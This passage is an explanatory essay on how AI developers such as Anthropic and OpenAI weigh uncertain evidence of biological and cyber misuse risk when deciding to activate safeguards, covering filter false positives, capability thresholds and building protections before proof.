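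Unneeded safeguards also hinder science. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* notes that the abilities useful for research, such as predicting chemical reactions or guiding experiments, could also help people make weapons. A filter that blocks dangerous requests will therefore block some legitimate ones. Suppose one biology question in a million comes from an attacker, and a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It would block about 5,000 legitimate questions for every question from an attacker.

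This objection is strongest when the only choice is between full access and none. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accepts that false positives are inevitable but describes ways to limit them. Anthropic's filters target a narrow range of information useful for long weapons projects, and vetted organisations can get exemptions. Safeguards that block less legitimate use are worth adding at a lower probability of danger, so improving the filters can strengthen the case for precaution as much as a more alarming trial result would.

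Anthropic also said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 did not need them. But a developer that requires strong evidence of safety before removing a safeguard may never get it, for the same reasons that it could not rule out the need for the safeguard at the start.

### What developers have done

Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Their reasoning is closer to an exclusion rule than to a significance rule, although the companies mostly rely on expert judgement and a mix of tests rather than a formal statistical limit.

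In October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below each danger threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too conservative. In May 2025 it released Opus 4 with stronger filters and security, although it had not determined that the model needed them.

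Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people that found no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI. Anthropic concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence either way about uplift, but that practical laboratory skill might be less of a barrier than many people thought.

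OpenAI took a precautionary approach when it classified ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online, as having "High" capability in biology, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, that rating requires security controls and, for public releases, safeguards against misuse. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. It also treats a single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to use it.

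In August 2026, OpenAI applied the same approach to cyberattacks. It could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra did reach that level, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. Waiting for proof would have left the model less protected for several weeks. But one confirmed case doesn't show how often such precautions are unnecessary, and the tests measured what Astra could do by itself, not how much it helped people.

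Developers require different levels of proof for different thresholds. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Doubt alone was therefore not enough for Anthropic to treat this threshold as crossed.

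Cost may partly explain the difference. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models above that threshold against even well-resourced attackers. Such protections are much harder to build than filters against novices. Under an expected-loss rule, a developer can reasonably require a higher probability that a model is dangerous before paying for more expensive protections. But a company could also move the threshold to avoid the expense. In his review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises a new definition that counts only models able to replace scarce human experts and leaves out other ways a model might help.

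Anthropic's current policy, from July 2026, sets no numerical limit on uplift. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. Anthropic must also explain in regular reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is closer to weighing expected losses, but readers can check the reasoning only if the company publishes the probabilities and losses it used. OpenAI's approach may change too, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting its main safety framework.

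A company can add safeguards to its own models because it is unsure, but it may need better evidence to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it convince governments and competitors to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made its public case weak.

### Building safeguards before the proof

In his essay for METR, Righetti distinguishes between when to start developing safeguards and when they must work reliably. Recent filters against chemical and biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build. A developer that starts building safeguards only after a trial finds a danger must either delay its next release or leave people exposed while it builds them.

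Righetti also expects that using safeguards early will make them less of a burden on science. Developers can test them under pressure and use customers' complaints to block fewer legitimate questions. Anthropic gave similar reasons for protecting Opus 4 early, saying it wanted to be prepared and to start improving the filters.

An inconclusive trial matters less once a company has built good filters, because being cautious then mostly means paying to run them. Filters do not solve the problem for models whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model. The developer has to make the decision before releasing such a model, and missing a danger does much more harm.

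Righetti recommends that companies also think in advance about which trial results would require them to use their safeguards. A developer could register a list of those results with its statistical plan and state what it will do if the interval contains both no effect and a dangerous one.
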